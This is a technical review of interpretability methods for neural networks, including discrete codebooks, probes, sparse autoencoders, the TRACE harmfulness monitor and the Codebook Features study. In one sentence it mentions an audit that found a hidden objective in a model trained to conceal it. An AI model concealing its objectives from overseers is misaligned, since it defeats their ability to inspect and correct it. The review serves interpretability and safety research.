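# Training discrete, readable codes into neural networks instead of recovering abstractions after training

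## Background: continuous representations and discrete codes

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In most of this work, researchers search the billions of numbers a network learned in training for units that a person can recognise, such as a topic or a step in a calculation. The alternative is to decide the form of some of those units before training. Engineers train the network so that part of its computation runs through a short numbered list of options, called discrete codes, and an observer can read off which option the network used for each input.

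Image and speech models have used discrete codes for years. In *Dynamic Latent Routing*, Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026) apply them to fine-tuning language models. They describe the method as the reverse of normal interpretability work, because training puts the abstraction in and nobody has to recover it later. To judge that claim, readers need to know what a language model's internal states look like and what happens when a code replaces them.

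### The vectors inside a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its own output to it, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

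h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is called the residual stream. This view of the transformer goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities for the next token.

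*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that each component reads from and writes to by addition. An early layer's output therefore stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it, so information can bypass a readable unit placed inside one layer.

The individual numbers in the residual stream mean little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word vectors, which it extends to the residual stream. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the coordinates now hold different numbers. Single coordinates are more likely to be meaningful inside the feed-forward part, where they are called neurons,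 because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its vector space.

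Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to represent them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference when features are seldom active at the same time.

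Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same trade-off with colours. They place red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A dark red of strength 1/3 lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon made of full red plus 2/3 each of green and blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. The point alone therefore doesn't determine the colour. If a colour can contain at most two of the three primaries, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. For networks with d dimensions and n features that are either on or off, they prove that a simple readout can recover almost every pattern with up to the order of d/log n active features, provided the directions are well spread. A guarantee for every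 pattern holds only up to the order of √d active features.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their results from toy models would apply to real networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues now cite ample evidence from trained models. The vector for "tie", for instance, is a mixture whose largest components represent clothing and competition results.

Because of superposition, researchers trying to recover features after training do not know how many there are or which directions represent them. They have to search for the features by training a second model on the frozen network's internal vectors. One such model is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from these vectors. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

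### A code with four options

A discrete code is one entry from a finite numbered list, used inside a network in place of a continuous vector or alongside one. The list is called the codebook, and each entry usually has its own learned vector. To pick an entry, the network scores every code against the current vector and keeps only the highest-scoring one, an operation called the hard argmax.

For example, suppose a codebook has four entries and the incoming vector is (0.9, 0.2). Each entry's score is its dot product with the vector, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

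| Code | Its vector | Score against (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.2 |

The network selects code 1 and passes (1, 0) to its next part, so writing down "1" records everything that went through. The vector (0.6, 0.5) would also have produced code 1, so nothing downstream can distinguish the two inputs. A choice among four codes carries at most log2(4) = 2 bits, and only if the network uses all four equally often. With frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average falls to 1.75 bits.

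Many systems pick the nearest code instead of the highest-scoring one. When all code vectors have the same length, as here, both rules pick the same code. The best-known example is the VQ-VAE, introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). Its encoder network turns an image into codes, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. With 512 codes, each choice carries up to 9 bits. Encoding a 128 × 128 colour image as a 32 × 32 grid of codes therefore reduces the number of bits by a factor of more than 42. The model was slightly less accurate than the same architecture with continuous vectors, needing 4.67 bits per dimension instead of 4.51 to describe a standard set of small photographs.

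In a more extreme test, van den Oord and colleagues compressed whole frames from a simulated 3D environment into three codes totaling 27 bits. The reconstructed frames kept much of the room layout and the nearby walls, but the decoder generated textures that the codes did not specify. A few bits can thus determine a large amount of output when the decoder has already learned what such scenes look like, so a low bit count doesn't mean a code is unimportant.

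### Training through a hard choice

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates how the error would change if each internal number changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Hard argmax gives this procedure no useful gradient. If the vector above changes from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.91, 0.2), code 1 still has the larger value, so the output remains (1, 0) and the error does not change. The derivative is therefore zero. At an exact tie, such as (0.5, 0.5), the output jumps from one code to another and the derivative does not exist. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same holds for a single yes-or-no choice, where the answer flips as the score crosses zero and is constant everywhere else.

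Engineers usually avoid the problem in one of three ways. The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network makes the hard choice on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the training procedure ignores the choice and copies the gradient at the output to the input. Suppose the network converts (0.9, 0.2) to the code (1, 0), and the error would fall if the first coordinate of the code were smaller. The procedure then shrinks the first coordinate of (0.9, 0.2), and after enough of these updates the network chooses a different code. The gradient is wrong by construction, and the 2013 paper calls the estimator "clearly" biased. The paper notes that the estimator has the right sign for one layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed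 through several layers. A common variant, which *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes, uses the slope of a softmax on the backward pass. Niculae and colleagues point out that both versions minimise a different function from the intended one, but find the updates informative enough to work in practice.

Gumbel-softmax sampling softens the choice itself. A plain softmax over the four scores above gives weights of about 0.50, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.17, and the blend of code vectors with those weights is (0.42, 0.08), which changes smoothly with the input. Dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, sharpens the blend: at a temperature of 0.1, code 1 gets 99.9% of the weight. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, add random noise to the scores first, so that other codes also get their turn. If πᵢ is the probability of code i, gᵢ its noise and τ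 the temperature, the weight of code i is

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so code i has the highest noisy score with probability exactly πᵢ. Low temperatures give nearly discrete samples but erratic gradients, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. On a model of handwritten digits with ten-way choices, their method reached an error of 101.5, compared with 110.9 for straight-through. They evaluated with hard choices, so the figure includes any loss from replacing the blends.

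A blend is still a continuous signal, however, and a network can exploit that. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network from scratch with a related soft-to-hard scheme and found that the decoder always learned to undo the softening, "so that no actual quantisation took place". Nominally discrete codes may have carried much more information during training than their number of bits implies.

Searching over candidates avoids differentiating through the discrete choice. The procedure tries several codes, measures the error each produces, keeps the best and trains the scoring part of the network to score it higher. With one choice among four codes, it can try them all. But each option needs its own pass through the later part of the network, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Ten choices in a row from four codes make 4¹⁰, or just over a million,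 combinations. Practical systems therefore sample candidates. Dynamic Latent Routing draws eight candidate sequences per training step and keeps the one that makes the training text most probable. Its choices stay discrete throughout, but it needs extra passes and cannot select a sequence that it never drew.

### Codebook collapse

Training can also result in codebook collapse, in which the network uses only a few of its codes. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes this as a longstanding difficulty that can be especially pronounced in large codebooks.

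Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, attribute unused codes to changes in the encoder during training. Each training step shifts the vectors of all inputs, but only the selected codes are updated to follow them. When a code goes unselected for a few steps, the vectors it used to represent drift closer to another code, and it may never be selected again. On a set of 30,000 face photographs, one standard method with 64-dimensional codes used 66% of a 64-entry codebook, 3% of a 1,024-entry one and almost none of an 8,912-entry one. Three per cent of 1,024 is about 31 codes, so a choice that could have carried 10 bits carried at most 5. The codes also become harder to interpret, because each one still in use has to represent more kinds of input, which brings back polysemanticity in discrete form.

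Several remedies for unused codes work. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports better results from periodically resetting idle codes to an average of recent encoder outputs. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) finds that standard methods depend heavily on the codes' starting positions and adds a constraint that makes the codes' distribution match the data's. Lu and colleagues shift the unused codes along with the encoder and reach full use at every codebook size they tried. But full use does not guarantee good codes. In the same experiments, another method used all 64 of its codes and scored 159 on a measure of image error, compared with about 23 for Lu and colleagues' method.

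### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Readable units can be discrete or continuous, and either kind can arise during or after training. "During training" here includes fine-tuning, since that also changes the network's weights; "after training" means that the network stays unchanged.

| | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Codebook Features: a language model whose hidden states pass through a learned codebook | k-means clustering: sort a frozen network's vectors into numbered groups |
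| Continuous | Weight-sparse transformers: language models trained with few connections, so that circuits stay small | Sparse autoencoders: a few active features, each with a strength |

Trained-in codes differ from sparse autoencoders both in being discrete and in being learned while the network trains. If they outperform sparse autoencoders, the advantage could come from either difference or from the combination. Discrete codes made after training are the natural control. Lu and colleagues noted that, for image models, one could save computation by training an ordinary autoencoder, freezing it and running k-means on its outputs. They suspected that the code layer does something useful during training, but knew of no study that had examined the effect.

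### Bottlenecks and side channels

A unit can be present during training without being part of the computation that produces the network's output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks designed to be readable, calls a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A probe fails this test because it only reads the model's activations, and deleting it leaves the model's text unchanged.

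Designs that pass the test can still differ in how much information bypasses the codes. In a bottleneck, all information must pass through the readable codes to reach the output. A side channel is any path around them. In the four-code example, a bottleneck passes on only (1, 0) and discards the original vector. If the network instead adds the code's vector to the original, as Dynamic Latent Routing does in the residual stream, the result is (1.9, 0.2). Code 1 affects this result, and changing it to code 3 would give (−0.1, 0.2), so the design can pass the test. But the 0.2 is also passed on, and the code number contains no information about it.

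Gao and colleagues still count designs with side channels as intrinsic, and describe them as giving up some fidelity for capability. That description is fair, but if such designs count, the label "intrinsic" doesn't specify how much of an output the codes account for. In a strict bottleneck the codes account for all of it, because they are the only path to the output, but a code may still have no stable meaning that a person could name.

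Comparing such designs requires measuring their accuracy, overhead and faithfulness. Accuracy is performance on the task compared with a similar network without the codes. Overhead is the extra computing needed for training and use, plus any human labelling. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation in terms of codes matches the computation that produced the output. Researchers usually test faithfulness by ablation, which means removing or replacing a code and checking whether the output changes as the code's supposed meaning predicts. High accuracy doesn't establish faithfulness, because a network with a wide side channel can score well while ignoring its codes.

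## Recovering abstractions after training: probes, sparse autoencoders and post hoc codebooks

Post hoc recovery, the search for features in a trained network, leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot reduce the model's accuracy. Nobody has to plan for interpretability before training, and anyone with access to the weights can do it. Google DeepMind (2025) released interpretability tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds separate tools for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

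Researchers can also analyze the same trained model again when their tools improve. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one step of an existing method and reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately, without altering either model. Improving the codebook of a network with trained-in codes would require training that network again.

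### Probes

A probe is the simplest post hoc tool. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used probes while building a safety monitor, to find the layer of a language model that best separates harmful from safe responses. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, they took 3,970 responses of each kind. They ran every response through the frozen model and saved the vector for its last token at each candidate layer. For each layer they then fitted a logistic regression, which computes

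p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the saved vector, w holds one learned weight per coordinate and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for harmful responses and close to 0 for safe ones. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the responses, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. Layer 20 gave the highest accuracy, 83.4%.

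This means that a weighted sum of layer 20's coordinates contains information about harmfulness, but not that any later layer computes that sum. The weights w belong to the probe, and the model may not use the direction they define. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes the same point about probes in general.

A network may make little use of information that is present in its activations. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four known hidden states. (X first posted the work in May 2026 and has since replaced its experiments.) At each step, the process emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. The transformer receives only the symbols. An ideal predictor would keep a running estimate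 of how likely each state is, and X could calculate that estimate exactly.

When the symbols strongly indicated the state, a linear probe recovered the estimate from the trained network with an R² of 0.925, where 1 is perfect. But a probe on an identical network with untrained weights did almost as well, with an error of 0.0319 compared with 0.0291 for the trained network. When the symbols were less informative, the two errors were nearly equal. A probe that received only the last four symbols, with no network, did better than both. The probe on the trained network was picking up information that the input already contained, so its success was not evidence that the network had learned to track the states.

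### Sparse autoencoders

A probe also needs a property chosen in advance and labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need neither. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the TopK version, which Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013, to OpenAI's language models. For a vector x with d coordinates, the encoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).

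It scores n features, where n is much larger than d, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder then computes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the active directions, each multiplied by its score. The learned offset b_pre centres the data. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the active features' strengths instead of setting a fixed limit on how many could be active, but the penalty also weakened the features that should have been active.

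The four-code example from the previous section shows how an SAE differs from a codebook. Suppose the SAE's encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with no offset. For the vector (0.9, 0.2) and k = 1, the SAE keeps feature 1 at strength 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0), whereas the codebook returned (1, 0). With k = 2, it also keeps feature 2 at strength 0.2 and reproduces the vector exactly. Reconstructing the SAE's output therefore requires the strengths of the active features as well as a list of them.

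Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in large SAEs stopped activating, a failure much like codebook collapse. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains inactive features on the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the features in the largest SAE were inactive.

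### Labelling the features

Training an SAE produces numbered features without descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that uses language models to write the descriptions. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE and records where each feature is active. Llama 3.1 70B then receives 40 short excerpts in which a feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. Finally, a language model uses the description to predict which excerpts in a new set activate the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

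Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions costs $200 per million features. Checking them with the cheaper of their scoring methods costs nearly $5,900 per million with Llama 70B and about $55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a small project, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), scoring also made up most of the cost, at $45 of the roughly $50 spent on labelling 540 features.

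A description of a feature can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop", because it rewarded finding the active cases more than excluding the inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues found that excerpts with the strongest activations led to descriptions that were too narrow, while excerpts sampled from the whole range of activations could lead to ones that were too broad. Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent to propose several descriptions instead of one, test them against the SAE and revise them.

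### Training costs

The best-documented large suite is *Gemma Scope* (2024), which contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features for the Gemma 2 models. Training it took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and required saving about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The successor suite for Gemma 3 needed about 110 petabytes of storage and has over a trillion trained parameters.

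Training a single SAE takes much less compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100 hours for one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But an SAE usually covers only one layer, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that the compute required grows with the number of layers, their width and the number of features. An SAE can also have more parameters than the model it explains, according to *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025).

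### Reconstruction error

SAEs leave part of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this share at 22.6% for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. For two of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the share was 17.7% with about 32,000 features and 14.6% with about 128,000.

Researchers test whether the missing part matters by replacing the original vector in the model with its reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted the next token only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common alternative measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the residual stream harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good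 by comparison.

The reconstruction error does no harm to users, since nobody has to run the model on reconstructions, but it limits the explanation. The model computes with the part the features miss, so that part acts like a side channel around them. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but low error alone doesn't show that the features are informative. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own feature, yet reveal no structure.

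### Unstable features and random baselines

Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features when only the random seed differs, although they should agree if SAEs found the model's own features. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists this result among the problems with SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs with similar functional behaviour need not have reproducible features. The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Paulo and colleagues found in their labelling experiments that about 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in a 16,000-feature SAE for the same model. They suggest that the larger SAE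 had learned more features specific to its training data.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the true features of artificial data, where those features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can therefore differ greatly in how many true features they recover.

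For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones. The version that did best kept each feature's direction close to its random starting direction throughout training.

| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
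| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the constrained SAEs could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. On the concept test, however, SAEs with completely fixed random directions matched normal ones at one sparsity level, with both scoring 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

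The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of its measures could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants from three random seeds each, and on several measures the best variant was different for each seed. Even the most reliable test, which trains small probes on SAE features across 113 datasets, had difficulty separating similar SAEs. Some published improvements and failures may therefore be due to chance.

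Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of the method itself. In SAEs' favor, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features get much better label scores than neurons, and that the effects of switching features on are easier to describe for a trained SAE than for a random one. SAEs can also reveal things nobody thought to look for. Garg and colleagues recount in the TRACE paper that Marks and colleagues used learned features in a 2025 audit to help uncover a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. Researchers would have had to suspect that objective before they could probe for it. The case for SAEs is weaker when researchers can already name and label a property, and Chanin notes that recent work has questioned the quality of SAEs compared with supervised baselines.

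### Recovered states compared with known ones

Artificial data can also show whether a network has discrete states to recover. Markovian Circuit Tracing used k-means to sort the trained transformers' vectors into four groups and matched each group to one of the four true states. It then estimated the process's transition probabilities by counting how often one group followed another. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

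| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Original vectors | SAE features | Untrained network | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the clear case, the untrained network does nearly as well as the trained one, even though the recovered states look convincing. Training made a definite difference only in the moderate case. There, X also replaced a vector with the average of one group and measured the distance between the model's output and the correct prediction for the corresponding state. The distance fell from 0.385 to 0.188, while the average of a wrong group left it at 0.394, so the groups affected the output in the expected way.

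The method failed in the hardest case, where the right and wrong groups had almost the same effect. The process still had four states, and the transformers still predicted its symbols almost as well as is theoretically possible. X suggests that the transformers represented the probabilities more smoothly, without four distinct regions. Post hoc clustering will return four groups even if the network doesn't represent four distinct groups.

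The SAE did not help in any of the three cases and made recovery worse in two. X tried only one small SAE, with 128 features and settings fixed in advance, so a better-tuned one might have done better. K-means also had an advantage because it was given the correct number of states, which nobody knows for a real language model.

### Codebooks fitted to frozen models

Discrete codes do not have to be part of a network's training. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits a codebook to the vectors of one layer in a frozen language model and treats the tokens that share a code as one concept. CLVQ-VAE, the method in Garg and colleagues' paper on cross-layer concepts, connects two layers. Its encoder adjusts a vector x from the lower layer slightly:

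z = (1 − α)x + α · LN(Wx + b),

where LN rescales its input to a standard size and α is a learned number no larger than 0.5. The method then replaces z with the nearest of, typically, a few hundred code vectors. A small transformer, the decoder, uses the resulting sequence of codes to predict the same text's vectors at the higher layer. Training minimises the prediction error, plus a small penalty on the distance between z and its code.

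The decoder also receives the vectors from before the replacement, so the explanation itself contains a side channel that bypasses the codes. Garg and colleagues intend this channel to carry low-level detail so that the codes can represent broader concepts.

The researchers tested the codes by finding the most influential word in each sentence, removing the direction of its code from the sentence's vector, and checking how well a probe could still classify the sentence. CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more often than any other method. On film reviews with the model RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell by 93%, to 6%. Guessing would give about 50% on this two-way task, so the edit mostly reversed the probe's answers rather than erasing the information. A codebook for a single layer caused almost the same drop, 92.8%. On Llama 2 7B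 the drops were only 2–13%. The test measures a separate probe, so, like all probing, it doesn't show that the language model uses the direction.

The codes carry meaning. In film reviews, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews accounted for 91% of the first code's uses, and positive reviews for 97% of the second's. Average purity, the share of a code's uses that fall in its matching class, was lower at 69%, compared with 50% for random assignment. In a small study with 14 people and 19 sentences, participants who saw only a word cloud for the relevant code correctly guessed the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary clustering. Effective use fell as codebooks grew, from 60% of a 50-entry codebook to 15% of a 1,200-entry one.

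TRACE applies the idea to safety monitoring. Garg and colleagues fitted 800 codes to each of three frozen 8-billion-parameter models, this time with a decoder that receives only the codes. Fitting a codebook took 3 to 16 hours on one H100 GPU. A small detector then processes the codes and the original vectors token by token and estimates whether the response is becoming harmful.

The codes were not essential to the detector's accuracy. On one of the two Qwen3-8B test sets, its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.836 with the original vectors alone, 0.817 with information from the codes alone and 0.835 with both. The codes also depended on supervision. Their training included a term that pushed harmful and safe responses towards different codes, and without it the codes-only score dropped to 0.703. When a language model named the codes from samples of their uses, it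 gave consistent names to 422 (53%) of the 796 codes with enough examples. These consistently named codes covered 46% of the tokens in the test set.

The codes can also guide edits. When a token's code is associated with harmful responses, TRACE moves the model's vector towards the vector of a similar harmless code. On prompts that had previously produced harmful answers from Qwen3-8B, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 87% to 31%, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. A simpler method that pushes every response towards refusal eliminated the harmful answers but also made the model refuse 96.5% of the safe prompts. Garg and colleagues caution that some of TRACE's reduction in harmful answers may come from poorer text, and that a code's name doesn't establish that the concept it names caused an edit or a prediction. With the edits switched off, the language model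 never receives the codes, so its output is the same as it would be without them.

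## Codebook Features: replacing activations with entries from a learned codebook

In *Codebook Features* (2023, published at ICML 2024), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman trained codes into the network itself rather than fitting them to a frozen model. They fine-tuned transformers whose attention heads and feed-forward blocks output a few entries from a learned codebook instead of their usual vectors, so the rest of the network has to work with those entries. This was the first full test of trained-in codes in language models, more than two years before Dynamic Latent Routing. Yu and colleagues do not mention it in their review of earlier research.

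### The codebook layer

For an activation vector a, the layer computes the cosine similarity with every code cᵢ in the codebook:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖).

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. The layer keeps the k codes most similar to the original activation a, adds their vectors together and passes on the sum in place of a.

With the four codes from the background section and k = 2, the layer turns (0.9, 0.2) into (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), while the sparse autoencoder reproduced it exactly. The layer adds the chosen codes without scaling them, so the codebook has to learn vectors whose sums are useful.

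In Tamkin and colleagues' design, each attention head can have its own codebook, placed just before the network projects the head's output into the residual stream. A feed-forward block can have one just before its output joins the stream. The stream itself stays intact, which makes deep networks easier to train. A codebook usually has 10,000 codes.

To save computing, they started from pretrained models and fine-tuned all the weights together with the codebooks. The loss has two parts:

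L = L_LM + λ · MSE(codebook output, stop-gradient(a)), with λ = 1.

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second term pulls the chosen codes towards the vector they replace. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the code vectors can keep growing until training becomes unstable. The stop-gradient ensures that the term adjusts only the codes and not the rest of the network, which Tamkin and colleagues found important for preserving the model's abilities. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the hard choice of codes, and codes that the layer did not choose receive no update.

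### A finite-state machine with 100 states

Nobody knows which features a network should learn from ordinary text, so Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset called TokFSM from a finite-state machine. The machine is always in one of 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and from each one it can move to 10 others with equal probability. The transformer receives the state numbers one digit at a time, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, it has to combine digits into states and learn which states can follow which.

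The trained transformers had four layers and four attention heads per layer. The table gives the share of digits that each model predicted correctly and the share of transitions in its generated sequences that were valid. Picking states at random would make 10% of transitions valid.

| Codebooks on | k | Codebook size | Correct digits | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
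| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Valid transitions are a more sensitive measure than the share of correct digits, which hardly changes because the next state is random and even the original model gets fewer than half the digits right. Codebooks on the attention heads alone barely reduced performance, but adding them to the feed-forward blocks with k = 1 made more than a third of the transitions invalid. Accuracy recovered as k rose. Codebook size also varies between the rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of k.

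The drop at k = 1 may be a training problem, since capacity appears sufficient. One choice from 10,000 codes can carry 13 bits, and identifying one of 100 states takes fewer than seven. Most codes went unused, with 11 active codes in the first layer's feed-forward codebook and 1,027 in the second layer's. Yet models that started with fewer codes were less accurate, so the surplus codes seem to help during training.

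Tamkin and colleagues looked more closely at the k = 1 model with codebooks everywhere, which is the least accurate model in the table and the easiest to read. In its last three feed-forward layers, they found codes that activate on the second digit of one state, such as code 2543, which activates on the 0 of state 40. Other codes represent a state and the digit that follows it, and the machine allows 686 such combinations. Each layer has only 128 neurons, too few for each feature to have its own.

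Codebook Features compares codes with neurons by treating each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it catches. For each code, the paper finds the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%. But superposition makes single neurons a weak baseline, and a probe or a sparse autoencoder would have been a harder test.

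Almost all codes in the early layers were pure, meaning that each activated for only one state. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the later layers are moving from identifying the state to predicting what follows it. If so, a label such as "state 40" suits an early code better than a late one. Some codes had a clear pattern but no obvious use, such as those that activate on every state with the same first digit, and others had no discernible pattern.

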